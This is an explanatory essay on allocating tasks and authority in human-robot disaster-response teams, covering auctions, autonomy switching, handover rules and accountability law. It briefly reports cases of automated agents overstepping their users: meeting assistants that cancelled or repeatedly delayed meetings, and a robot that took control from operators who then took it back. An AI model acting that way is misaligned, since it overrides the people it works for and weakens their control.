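*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a task auction without an auctioneer. In its consensus-based bundle algorithm, each member keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for every task and who made it. Each member first builds a bundle of tasks, repeatedly adding the one that brings the most extra value and skipping any for which someone else has bid more. Members then exchange lists with whoever is in radio range and keep the higher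 bid for each task. A member that finds it has been outbid drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated the value of those later tasks assuming it would also do the lost one. These two steps repeat until the lists stop changing.

In the example, with one task each, the drone bids 11 for the street and the robot bids 9. After they compare lists, the robot gives up the street and takes the roof, for a total cost of 11. The bundle algorithm therefore gives the same poor answer as taking the lowest-cost pair first. Each bid reflects only the task's value to the bidder, so the robot can't bid more than 9 for the street, however much worse it would do on the roof.

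Choi and colleagues prove that the members end up with a conflict-free assignment worth at least half as much as the best one. The assignment here meets that guarantee, with a value of 11 + 2 = 13 out of a possible 19, or 68%. But it uses more than twice as much time or battery power as the best one, so a guarantee about value may not help much when those are limited.

The proof requires radio links that connect the whole team, directly or through other members, and the guarantee of half the value assumes that members share an accurate picture of the situation. The scores must also have diminishing gains, meaning that a task is never worth more to a member because that member already has another one. Searching a building can easily break this condition. Suppose two rooms on the third floor are worth 12 each, the climb costs 8 and checking a room costs 1. The first room adds 12 − 8 − 1 = 3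 to a robot's score, and the second adds 12 − 1 = 11 because the robot is already upstairs.

*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses the bundle algorithm for satellites whose scores lack diminishing gains, and adjusts the bids so that the satellites can still reach agreement. A different problem arises when the value of a task depends on what other members are doing. Two drones might each bid 10 to search neighbouring rooms, but if a hole in the wall lets either drone see most of both rooms, the two searches together might be worth only 12. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) avoids this by accepting one bid at a time across the whole team, after which every member recalculates, but this takes more rounds of messages. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular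 Maximization* (2026) lets members bid with incomplete information and measures how far the bids overstate the result. In the drone example, the bids total 20 for a result worth 12, so they overstate it by a factor of about 1.7.

Lost messages can disrupt task allocation more than awkward scores do. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots dividing up ten places to visit. With perfect communication, a version of the bundle algorithm for irregular messaging reached a complete allocation without conflicts in all 100 trials, and the allocation then remained stable in 98. With half the messages lost, it reached a complete allocation in 35 trials and a stable one in 9.

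Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials. In one, each robot predicts what its teammates will choose. In the other, each robot solves the whole assignment problem itself and sends no allocation messages. The second method was almost certain to succeed in this test because every robot started with the same correct data. It would be less reliable on a site where each drone has seen a different part of the damage.

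The bundle algorithm did much better in full missions, where the robots could correct their plans as they moved. Across 24 kinds of poor communication, the robot with the longest route travelled an average of 26.9 steps with the bundle algorithm and 24.5 with the best method.

Lott and Honary also show that the division of work depends heavily on what the software minimises. When the robots planned everything in advance with perfect communication, the bundle algorithm's routes had a median total length of 61.5 steps, but the longest route had a median of 40, so one robot travelled most of the distance. The method without allocation messages needed 70 steps in total but only 22.5 for the longest route. It would use more battery but reach the last casualty much sooner.

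### From fixed lists to shifting roles

Unlike these robots, people have opinions, and their performance on a task is harder to express as a fixed number. For a long time, designers used a simpler method. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better, as part of a report on air traffic control. They judged people better at noticing faint signals, improvising and using judgement, and machines faster, stronger and better at repetition. A designer could use the list to give each function to whichever side was better at it.

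Lists of what people and machines each do better go out of date, since software now recognises many patterns better than people do. They also describe people and machines in general, but an operator has to choose between a particular firefighter who has been working for four hours and a particular drone in thick smoke.

Fatigue alone can change the best assignment during a mission. Suppose a firefighter's first climb up the tower takes 4 units of effort, the second 6 and the third 9, while a ground robot's climb always takes 5. Total effort is lowest if the firefighter does the first climb and the robot does the rest. The best assignment can also depend on a person's skill and whether they dislike the task.

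Some tasks should stay with people whatever the costs are. If deciding which of two casualties to reach first has a cost of 1 for the robot and 5 for the operator, the software will assign the decision to the robot unless people have added a constraint that prevents that assignment.

"Adaptive automation" systems move tasks between people and machines as conditions change. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on such systems by David Kaber and Mica Endsley. When the machine did more, participants didn't feel they had less to do, because they were also monitoring it. Handing over a task may therefore free less of a person's time than the cost table suggests.

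Little is known about how the division of work develops over months. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants from 2007 to 2024. Most dealt with assigning roles, delegating and coordinating, while few looked at how teams form or improve in the long run.

### Who should do the allocating?

Workers might resent taking orders from a scheduling program, even a good one. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of the hypothesis that people would be happiest with partial control. Each of 24 participants worked with a PR2 robot and a human assistant to fetch and build eight kits of Lego parts, which made 16 jobs. People could fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch, at two minutes per kit.

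Each participant worked under three arrangements: allocating all the jobs, choosing only their own and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot allocate everything. The robot always decided the order of the jobs, using a program designed to spread the work evenly.

The participants liked full robot control best. The more authority they had, the less efficiently the team worked and the less they wanted to work with the robot again. They also tended to give themselves too much work. In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same program secretly produced the schedule. People valued this human partner more than the robot, but giving the partner authority over the team improved their opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human.

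The task suited the software, though. Participants took about five minutes of each roughly fifteen-minute trial to allocate the jobs, while the program could do it in seconds. The software also had all the relevant information, since the experimenters had timed every worker beforehand and nothing unexpected happened. On the damaged site, a firefighter might smell gas on the staircase that the software calculates is the quickest route. The 2015 paper cites studies in which veteran operators sometimes beat optimisation programs by using rules of thumb. The participants averaged 27 years old, came from around a university campus and only had to accept the robot's decisions for a quarter of an hour at a time. Someone who has done a job for twenty years might feel differently about a robot assigning the work.

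Participants' awareness of the team also got worse as the robot took over more of the allocation, an effect the first experiments didn't measure. In the 2017 paper, the researchers used the same three arrangements but stopped the work partway through and asked participants what each team member was doing, had done and would do next. They counted every job that a participant wrongly named or left out. For example, if the assistant was fetching one kit and building another, and the participant got the fetching right but named two wrong building jobs, that made three mistakes: two wrong jobs and one missing.

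In an experiment on preferences from the same paper, participants said which jobs they liked, and the robot then followed their wishes, ignored them or did the opposite. People were usually willing to give up their favourite jobs if it helped the team. Following their wishes could backfire when it left them idle. In a further experiment, every schedule took the same time, but people's sense of how fast the team was working varied with the jobs they got and how busy they were.

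### Artificial trust and fairness

Allocation software needs to know what each person can do, and in the Lego experiments this took a training round with a stopwatch. Arsha Ali and colleagues at the University of Michigan proposed in 2022 that a robot could learn it on the job. They use the term "artificial trust" for the machine's estimate that a member is able to do a task. It is separate from a person's trust in a machine. In simplified form, the software gives each task to the member with the highest

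artificial trust × reward − cost

Suppose a person or robot has to carry a 20 kg pump, and success is worth 12 points. The software treats a firefighter's maximum load as equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50 kg. Three quarters of that range is 20 kg or more, so artificial trust is 0.75. Using the firefighter deducts 4 points, so the firefighter scores 0.75 × 12 − 4 = 5. A ground robot is certain to succeed, but using it deducts 6 points, so it scores 12 − 6 = 6 and gets the pump. If the software had already recorded the firefighter carrying 30 kg, artificial trust would be 1 and the firefighter would get the pump with a score of 8.

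In Ali and colleagues' simulations of one human and one robot, this method earned more reward than the alternatives tested, even when the software started with no information about the human's abilities. But the humans were simulated too, and real people get tired, hide injuries or refuse tasks. The method could also get stuck. In the pump example, the robot gets the job because the software's estimate of the firefighter's ability is uncertain, so the software gets no data showing that the firefighter would have been the better choice, unless another task provides it.

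A fairness rule can help divide tasks. Houston Claure and colleagues (2020) designed an algorithm that learns how skilled each person is but also guarantees everyone a minimum share of the turns. They tested it in a cooperative two-player game of Tetris in which software decided who placed each block. The fairness of the split significantly affected how much people trusted the software. The minimum share treats the weaker player better and also keeps giving the software evidence about that player.

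People judge fairness by more than whether the work is split equally. In a 2020 study with 30 participants, Mai Lee Chang and colleagues varied whether a robot avoided keeping its human partner waiting and whether it made an effort at jobs it was slow at. Both behaviours could make the robot seem fairer without slowing the team down. Effort alone was enough when most of the jobs suited the robot, but both behaviours were needed when most suited the human. A firefighter might likewise resent a ground robot that waits at the bottom of the stairs, even if the software is correct to keep it there.

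### Who can help, and what do they need?

In the assignment problem, each task goes to one member, but on a damaged site many tasks need several. Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed a method called coactive design for such cases and published a full account of it in 2014. Its main tool is interdependence analysis, in which the designer breaks a task into steps and asks who could do each step and who could help. A colour code shows whether a member can do the step reliably alone, do it less reliably, only contribute, or not do it at all.

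For example, someone has to close a leaking valve in the basement of the north tower:

| Step | Who can do it | Who can help |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the valve | Ground robot, unless rubble blocks the way | Drone, by scouting the route |
| Choose the right valve | Operator, who has the plant's drawings | Ground robot, by sending pictures of the labels |
| Turn it | Ground robot, unless the valve is stiff | Firefighter, by loosening it |
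| Check that the leak has stopped | Drone with a gas sensor | Firefighter with a handheld detector |

The designer then works out what must be observable, predictable and directable for the help to work. The operator can't choose a valve without seeing the labels, so the robot's camera picture has to be observable from the van. The firefighter needs to keep their hands clear when the robot starts turning, so its movements have to be predictable, perhaps with a spoken countdown. The robot also has to be directable, so that the operator can tell it to stop or move to another valve if they spot a mistake.

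The analysis shows that the whole job depends on the operator at the second step, so it will stall if the radio fails. A table of costs would not have shown this weakness, only that the ground robot is the cheapest team member to send. The fire service could fix the weakness cheaply by giving the firefighter a copy of the drawings and letting the robot send its pictures directly to a handheld screen.

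Johnson's team used the method to design its control system for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest, and won the virtual round in 2013. The result is encouraging, but one win by a skilled team doesn't show how much the method contributed. The analysis takes a lot of work and covers only the tasks and helpers the designer thought of.

### When a member is lost

Losing one member can change the jobs of several others. Suppose a firefighter joins the drone and the ground robot, and can search the street at a cost of 4 but isn't allowed on the roof. The best assignment is still the drone on the roof and the robot in the street, with the firefighter in reserve. If the drone crashes, the robot has to move to the roof at a cost of 10, and the firefighter takes over the street. The total cost rises from 5 to 14. Software that only reassigned the drone's task, without moving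 anyone else, would leave the roof unsearched, because the firefighter is the only free member and isn't allowed there.

Without a central planner, the rest of the team has to notice when a member is lost. In the bundle algorithm example, the drone won the job of searching the street with a bid of 11. If it crashes, that bid stays on everyone else's list, and nobody searches the street because the robot's bid of 9 and the firefighter's bid of 8 are lower. The team needs an extra rule that cancels the bids of a member that has been silent for too long.

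It is hard to choose how long a drone should be out of contact before its tasks are reassigned. Northrop Grumman's display marked a drone as out of contact after seven seconds, but on the damaged site the radio drops for minutes at a time. With a limit of ten seconds, drones that are still working would often lose their tasks, and with a limit of five minutes, a casualty could be left waiting. The best limit probably depends on the task. Searching a street twice wastes a few minutes, while two robots that enter the same narrow shaft may block each other. Lott and Honary's simulations give some idea of the waste, though they tested lost messages rather than lost robots. When communication was poor, robots using one method made an average of 3.4 visits per ten-target mission to places that a teammate had already reached.

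If a person drops out, the team also loses the help they were giving. In the valve example, the software might not detect a problem when the firefighter leaves, because the robot is turning the valve. But the interdependence table shows that the robot could not turn a stiff valve without the firefighter's help.

Losing the person or machine that allocates tasks may disrupt a team the most. The awareness test in the 2017 paper asked participants who would finish the remaining jobs if the robot were no longer available. Participants knew least about the team when the robot had allocated everything, which is also when its loss would leave them the most to work out. Gombolay and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Endsley and Kaber in which more automation improved performance as long as it worked, but left people doing much worse when it failed. An operator could prepare for this by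 allocating some of the work by hand from time to time, even though the software would do it faster.

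## Rules and responsibility inside a self-governing team

When the radio link to the van fails, the team loses the operator, who hands out jobs, approves risky actions, settles clashes and answers questions. Suppose that at that moment two drones are about to fly up the same stairwell, and a third is waiting for permission to enter a room where a firefighter is working. The machines can still communicate with each other and the firefighters over short distances. To carry on, they need rules about who decides in the operator's place, what nobody may do, how to end a disagreement, which questions have to wait for a person and how to behave while waiting.

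### Checking an action before taking it

The most direct method is to write permissions, prohibitions and obligations into the software, so that each machine checks every action against them first. On the damaged site, three of the rules might be:

- A drone may enter any room that has nobody in it.
- A drone must not come within three metres of a firefighter who hasn't agreed to it.
- After a minute of radio silence, the nearest drone must climb to relay the signal.

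Two rules will eventually clash. If the only way up is a narrow staircase with a firefighter on it, the nearest drone can't both climb and keep its distance. Ranking the rules solves this. If the ban on getting close outranks the duty to climb, the drone stays where it is and the next-nearest drone climbs instead. But someone has to foresee the clash, and twenty rules contain 190 pairs that might conflict. Software can search for conflicts in advance if the rules are written in a formal language, such as the temporal logic in Chen and colleagues' system.

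The check also depends on the machine's sensors. If a drone's camera misses an unconscious worker under a tarpaulin, the drone will classify the room as empty and fly in without detecting any rule violation.

A stricter version lists what a member may do and forbids everything else. Gillespie, in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), calls this list the member's "authorised power". A machine that needs to do something not on the list refers the decision to its superior, and the chain of superiors ends with a human team leader. If no safe action is available, the machine switches to a fail-safe mode and informs the rest of the team. Gillespie argues that this allows teams to use AI whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, because the limits apply whatever the AI proposes.

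Referring a decision upwards only works if a superior can be reached, though. If the van were out of contact, a drone with tight limits would keep dropping into its fail-safe mode. The fire service could name a deputy in advance, such as the senior firefighter inside the fence, or write a second, wider set of limits for periods without radio contact.

### A simple controller in reserve

Checking a single action works less well for flying, where danger builds over several seconds. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed an alternative, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor measures how close the machine is to a safety limit. Near the limit, the monitor switches control to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified.

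Suppose a drone is flying at 5 metres a second towards the no-go zone round the storage tanks, and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v²/2a = 25/5 = 5 metres

If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the drone can cover another metre between checks. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the simple controller at least six metres from the boundary, and the simple controller then only has to brake. At twice the speed, the distance grows to 22 metres. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the brakes, but not the planner, which could be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

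The F-16 rescue system that Lawless cites works in a similar way. It acts only when it is almost too late to avoid the ground, so it rarely interferes with pilots who are flying low on purpose.

The proof applies only when its assumptions hold. If satellite positioning is wrong by five metres, as it could be for the CCAST swarm at Fort Campbell, the error takes up most of a six-metre margin before the drone starts braking. Braking isn't always safe, since a drone that stops in a burning corridor will soon be lost.

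### Votes and quorums

When two drones reach the same stairwell, they can follow a fixed order of precedence, such as letting the lower serial number go first, instead of voting. Voting is more useful when several members have evidence about the same question.

Suppose three drones look at a heap of rubble. Each has an 80% chance of detecting a casualty who is there and a 20% chance of a false alarm if nobody is, and their errors are independent. The voting rule then makes a large difference:

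| Drones that must report a casualty | Casualties found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Two | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.8% |

The number of reports a team should require depends on the consequences of acting, so a majority isn't always the best choice. One report should be enough to send a ground robot for a closer look, because an unnecessary look wastes a few minutes. The team might want two or three before it pulls a firefighter away from another casualty. The figures will be too optimistic if the same smoke causes errors in all three cameras, and they also assume that every report is honest.

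A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part in or agree to a decision. It matters most when the team splits. If walls divide the sixteen machines into groups of ten and six, each group might appoint its own coordinator, and the two coordinators might issue contradictory orders. Requiring nine votes prevents this, because two groups can't both have nine members. But if the team splits into two groups of eight, neither can appoint a coordinator, so each machine also needs a rule for carrying on without one.

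Majority voting is also a poor way to settle disagreements between people and machines. Twelve drones could outvote two firefighters about whether a staircase is safe, even though only the firefighters have to climb it. The fire service would presumably want to give the firefighters a veto.

### Institutions for machines

Rules written before a mission may stop fitting the situation, so some researchers want teams to be able to change them. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted, including clear membership, rules that suit local conditions, a say for the people the rules affect, monitoring, penalties that start small and grow, and low-cost ways to settle disputes.

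In 2012, Jeremy Pitt of Imperial College London and two colleagues translated six of the eight principles into formal logic. They tested them on simulated agents that contributed to a common pool and drew from it, and concluded that the six principles were enough to make an institution of this kind last. Pitt also distinguishes between the ability to do something and the power to give it effect within the group. Any drone can transmit "the north tower is clear", but the message changes the team's plan only if the sender is the search coordinator. If the coordinator falls silent, the others can vote to give the role to another member.

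On the damaged site, the drones might share two chargers that each take 20 minutes per battery, which allows six charges an hour. A drone that claims urgency too often might lose its place in the queue for the first offence and its right to claim urgency after the third. If smoke cuts flight times, the drones could vote to charge the emptiest battery first instead of taking turns.

This may be more elaborate than one fire service needs, because its engineers can program the drones to follow the rules. It makes more sense when the drones belong to several organisations with different priorities. Small initial penalties are useful in both cases, since a drone that appears to break a rule may just have a faulty battery sensor. However, a team that rewrites its own rules is harder to test in advance, and it is harder to establish afterwards who was responsible for a bad rule.

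### Who may switch the level of autonomy

Variable autonomy, sometimes called adjustable autonomy, requires a rule about who or what may change a machine's level of autonomy. Only the operator can change it under human initiative, and only the software can under robot initiative, while mixed initiative allows either to change the level and to reverse the other's changes.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a mixed-initiative system for a wheeled robot with two levels: joystick control, and autonomous driving to a point on a map. A planner that ignores sensor noise and unexpected obstacles calculates how fast the robot should ideally be moving towards its goal. Subtracting the actual speed, s_R, from this ideal speed, s_E, gives the error:

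e_t = s_E − s_R

A single bad reading shouldn't trigger a switch, so the software keeps a running average that gives the newest error a weight of 6%:

E_t = 0.06 e_t + 0.94 E_(t−1)

Suppose the robot has been doing well, so E is zero, and then stops because the operator is busy. The error jumps to its maximum of 0.1 metres a second, which is set by limits on the robot's acceleration. E is 0.006 after one update and 0.046 after ten, and it passes 0.07 on the twentieth.

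In the first version, the software switched the level whenever E exceeded 0.07, whoever was in control. Chiou and colleagues had found this threshold by replaying earlier trials to see which settings best matched when human operators had switched. In a pilot test, the software switched far too often. The second version uses fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly "medium" and partly "large". It switches the level if the error is large, unless the robot is reversing, since a reversing robot is probably getting itself out of trouble. For a robot that isn't reversing, "large" starts to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074, so the fuzzy logic hardly moves the threshold, and the exception for reversing probably matters more.

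Sixteen people tried this version on a simulated robot. Sensor noise disrupted the autonomous driving in one part of the course, and in another the participants had to compare pictures of rotated objects. They finished in 374 seconds on average with mixed initiative, 392 with robot initiative and 419 with human initiative. They found the task least demanding with robot initiative, when the software made all the switches. The software switched about three times per trial, while people in sole charge switched about ten times, so many of the human switches were probably unnecessary.

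The comparison is biased towards the software, however, because the same people had done the human-initiative trials seven months earlier and may have improved with practice. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative trial, and none for four participants.

### Conflicts over control

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building and varied the order of the trials to control for practice. Twelve people searched three areas for hazard signs and for stuffed animals representing casualties, with a meerkat for a living casualty and a teddy bear for a dead one. They averaged 328 seconds with human initiative, 350 with mixed initiative and 366 with the joystick alone. Human initiative was significantly faster than the joystick, but mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either.

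Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts over control. When an operator drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the robot stopped making progress towards the goal on its map. The software treated this as poor performance and took over, then the operator took control back. The switch counts fit this explanation. With mixed initiative, the software switched 3.4 times per trial and people switched 11.7 times. People switched 2.6 times more per trial than when they were in sole charge, which is about the increase we would expect if they reversed most of the software's switches. Trials with more switches by the software also took longer, although the software may have stepped in more often for people who were struggling.

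The switching rule does not account for why the robot has slowed down. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting the operator's intentions, explaining each switch and letting either side refuse a handover. A simpler remedy might be a button that stops the software from taking over for the next 30 seconds.

Familiarity may help too. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), ten people each completed five simulated trials with mixed initiative. Those who felt that they and the robot understood each other better made fewer switches and finished sooner. The sample is small, so this is only a hint, and a smooth trial might itself make people feel that they understand the robot.

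### A handover rule with a time limit

Mixed initiative assumes that both sides can respond. On the damaged site, a machine may need a decision from someone who is busy, injured or out of contact. Suppose a drone detects a heat source behind a half-open door, under a cracked ceiling that its downdraught might bring down. A complete rule could look like this:

1. Send the operator a picture, the question "Go in?" and a note of what will happen if there is no answer.
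2. If the van's computer doesn't confirm receipt within two seconds, send the question to the senior firefighter instead.
3. Once a computer or handset has confirmed receipt, wait 30 seconds.
4. If the answer is yes, go in. If it is no, or there is no answer, stay out, mark the door on the shared map and search the next room.
5. Ignore any answer that arrives after the limit.

The confirmation in step 2 lets the drone distinguish a dead link from a busy operator, so it doesn't wait for someone who never received the question. If neither person can receive it, the drone should stay out without waiting. Step 5 prevents a late "yes" from sending the drone in when a firefighter is already standing under the ceiling.

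The time limit depends on how quickly people answer. If the chance that an available operator still hasn't replied after t seconds is e^(−t/10), the average reply takes ten seconds. About 5% of questions would then still be open after 30 seconds, and 0.25% after a minute. Doubling the limit from 30 seconds to a minute would catch nearly all the slow replies, but the drone would waste twice as long whenever the operator couldn't answer at all.

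When nobody responds to a machine, the default should be the action that is easier to undo if it proves wrong. If a drone asks permission to leave a burning corridor, silence should mean yes, because the drone can return later but a ceiling collapse can't be undone. By this standard, the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's software had the wrong default, because it fired a weapon unless someone objected within 30 seconds.

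Even defaults that seem harmless can cause problems. Around 2000, Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants that could reschedule their meetings. When one researcher didn't answer in time, his assistant cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The whole team also needs a default response to a lost link. Many drones fly home automatically, but if all twelve did this at once, the search would stop and they would crowd the landing area. It would be better for each drone to continue its current job and leave only when its battery requires it.

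### Deciding before the mission

Teams have no time to design such rules during an emergency. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams agree before a mission on when each robot's autonomy will rise or fall. The agreement, which Webb and Hunt call a concept of operations for variable autonomy, sets out the available levels, from full autonomy to remote driving, and what triggers a change between them. It also covers what the robots must report, which actions the rules of engagement permit, and where the responsibilities of users, commanders, technicians and manufacturers begin and end.

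The triggers combine people's trust in the robot with the moral stakes. An unreliable drone near civilians would drop to a lower level of autonomy, either because a person steps in or because the drone hands back control. A slow rover mapping an empty building might have full autonomy. Webb and Hunt say less about combinations such as a highly trusted robot facing a grave decision. Their general argument suggests that a human should decide, because they think some decisions require more trust than a robot can or should earn.

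Some decisions depend on values because the law and the mission's goals don't settle what to do. In one example, a robot is watching a target building when a civilian needs help to evacuate. The robot should pass the choice between the two tasks to a person. On the damaged site, the fire service might let only people decide which of two casualties to reach first, whether to give up on a search, and whether to risk a firefighter to save a stranger.

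Investigators could also use the plan after the mission to check whether a machine failed, someone stepped outside their role, or the plan itself was bad. Webb and Hunt admit that teams assembled hastily in an emergency will have little time to write a plan, and suggest standard plans for each field, such as the emergency services.

This is a sensible proposal, but it is still an outline, and nobody has shown that it makes teams perform better. It also depends on robots recognising morally difficult situations and being able to contact a person. For each decision reserved for a person, a plan for a hostile environment also needs to specify what the robot does if nobody answers. A drone that has found two casualties and can't contact anyone will affect who gets help first even if it just hovers.

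### Who answers for the result

Suppose the fire service had chosen the opposite default, so that silence counted as permission. The drone flies in after 30 seconds without a reply, the ceiling falls and a worker dies. The operator didn't answer, a fire chief approved the default, an engineer set the time limit and a manufacturer sold the drone as fit for damaged buildings.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to machines because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine has no criminal intent. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could therefore commit what would be a war crime without anyone being fairly to blame. The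 usual reply is that commanders are directly responsible for choosing to use a weapon, as they are with artillery. This reply is much weaker when they couldn't have foreseen roughly what the weapon would do.

In civil law, someone usually pays, but establishing who may take years. An injured worker might sue the fire service for negligence or the manufacturer over a defective product. Gillespie therefore makes it a design requirement that an enquiry can trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. A team whose machines swap tasks every few seconds can meet this requirement only if it keeps a record of who authorised what.

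The law on self-driving cars is further ahead. Gillespie describes a proposal by the law commissions of England and Scotland to make the organisation behind a self-driving system responsible for how it drives. Parliament largely adopted the idea in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from most driving offences. The car can signal them to take over, but it must give them enough time, and they stay immune until that time runs out. The fire service could apply the same principle and not blame an operator for anything that happens before they could reasonably have taken over.

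In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. A drone that keeps mapping a room while a casualty in it waves for help fails this condition, even if an operator is watching. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept that they are morally responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires someone to approve every action. In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues added that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

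Organisations often fail to match responsibility to control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but the company had designed a job in which one person watched a car that nearly always drove itself. People tend to assign more responsibility to a human whose partner is an AI, which would make such outcomes more likely.

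### The rules in 2026

The most detailed official rules concern weapons. The main US text is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, but a weapon must complete its attack within limits of time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

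The directive's 2023 wording may already be out of date. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for systems that are "steerable" and "controllable", with clear lines of accountability. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) suggests that the update could signal a major change in policy.

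According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a version of the US military's targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes humans initiating actions today and future systems in which AI would initiate them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the AI-initiated actions are in the future, but a person who monitors an AI's attacks has less control than one who starts them.

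The British government has avoided setting a fixed rule about who must trigger an attack. Krause (2021) reported in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* that the government considered existing law sufficient and saw no need for a new treaty. In a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and for clear human responsibility throughout a system's life. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, turned such principles into instructions for the armed forces.

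The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, although no treaty deals specifically with them. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. In 2019, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that humans can't transfer accountability to machines.

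In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what a treaty on autonomous weapons might contain (Prompt Media, *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială*, 2026). The convention's members met in Geneva that November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). The members settled on two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. The head of the UN's disarmament office called this a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Campaigners including Human Rights Watch had warned that autonomous weapons erode accountability (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

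None of these weapons rules covers a rescue drone. The fire service has to rely on general law about negligence, workplace safety and defective products, which gives it little guidance on how long a drone should wait for an answer.

### Strict rules or room for judgement

Strict rules are useful because engineers can test them before a mission and investigators can check afterwards whether a machine obeyed them. Investigators can tell from a flight log whether a drone came within three metres of a firefighter, but they would find it much harder to establish whether the drone used good judgement.

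But strict rules can leave a capable machine underused. Krause describes a trade-off between a system's self-sufficiency (what it can handle without help) and its self-direction (what it may decide for itself). Giving a limited system too much freedom encourages people to trust it too much, while giving a capable system too little makes them miss opportunities to use it well. As AI improves, keeping old limits will mean missing more of these opportunities, so the fire service should review the limits regularly.

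Strict rules probably work best where a mistake would be irreversible and the machine can reliably detect that it is near the limit. The no-go zone round the storage tanks meets both conditions, as long as the drone can determine its position. The drones might as well choose the order in which they search rooms, since that meets neither condition.

The three-metre rule is a harder case. It protects firefighters from rotor blades, but it would keep a drone from bringing an air supply to a firefighter who had collapsed and couldn't agree to its approach. The fire service could add an exception for unconscious people, but the drone would then have to judge whether someone is unconscious.

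## Jamming, deception and losses

The rules of a self-governing team depend on accurate position data and honest reports, and in a hostile environment the team may have neither. Communication links can also fail for longer than planned, and some machines are lost.

### Lost and delayed links

Steering by video usually fails first, because it needs a continuous stream of pictures with little delay. An order such as "search the third floor" fits in one short message, so it can get through a link that drops every few seconds. When nothing gets through, the machines can continue their current jobs and follow their default rules. The operator sees only each machine's last reported position, so a crashed drone looks the same on the display as one working normally behind a thick wall.

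DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition, tested robot teams with no GPS and patchy radio contact. In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, eight teams had an hour each to search a course of tunnels, caves and urban structures. Only one person per team could direct the robots. Teams earned a point for each object they identified and located to within five metres. The 40 objects included backpacks and mannequins representing survivors.

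*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) reports that CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, tied on 23 points with CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. CERBERUS won because it had scored its last point slightly earlier, but it still missed 17 of the 40 objects. MARBLE came third with 18 points, followed by Explorer with 17, CoSTAR with 13, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB with 7, and two teams with 2 each.

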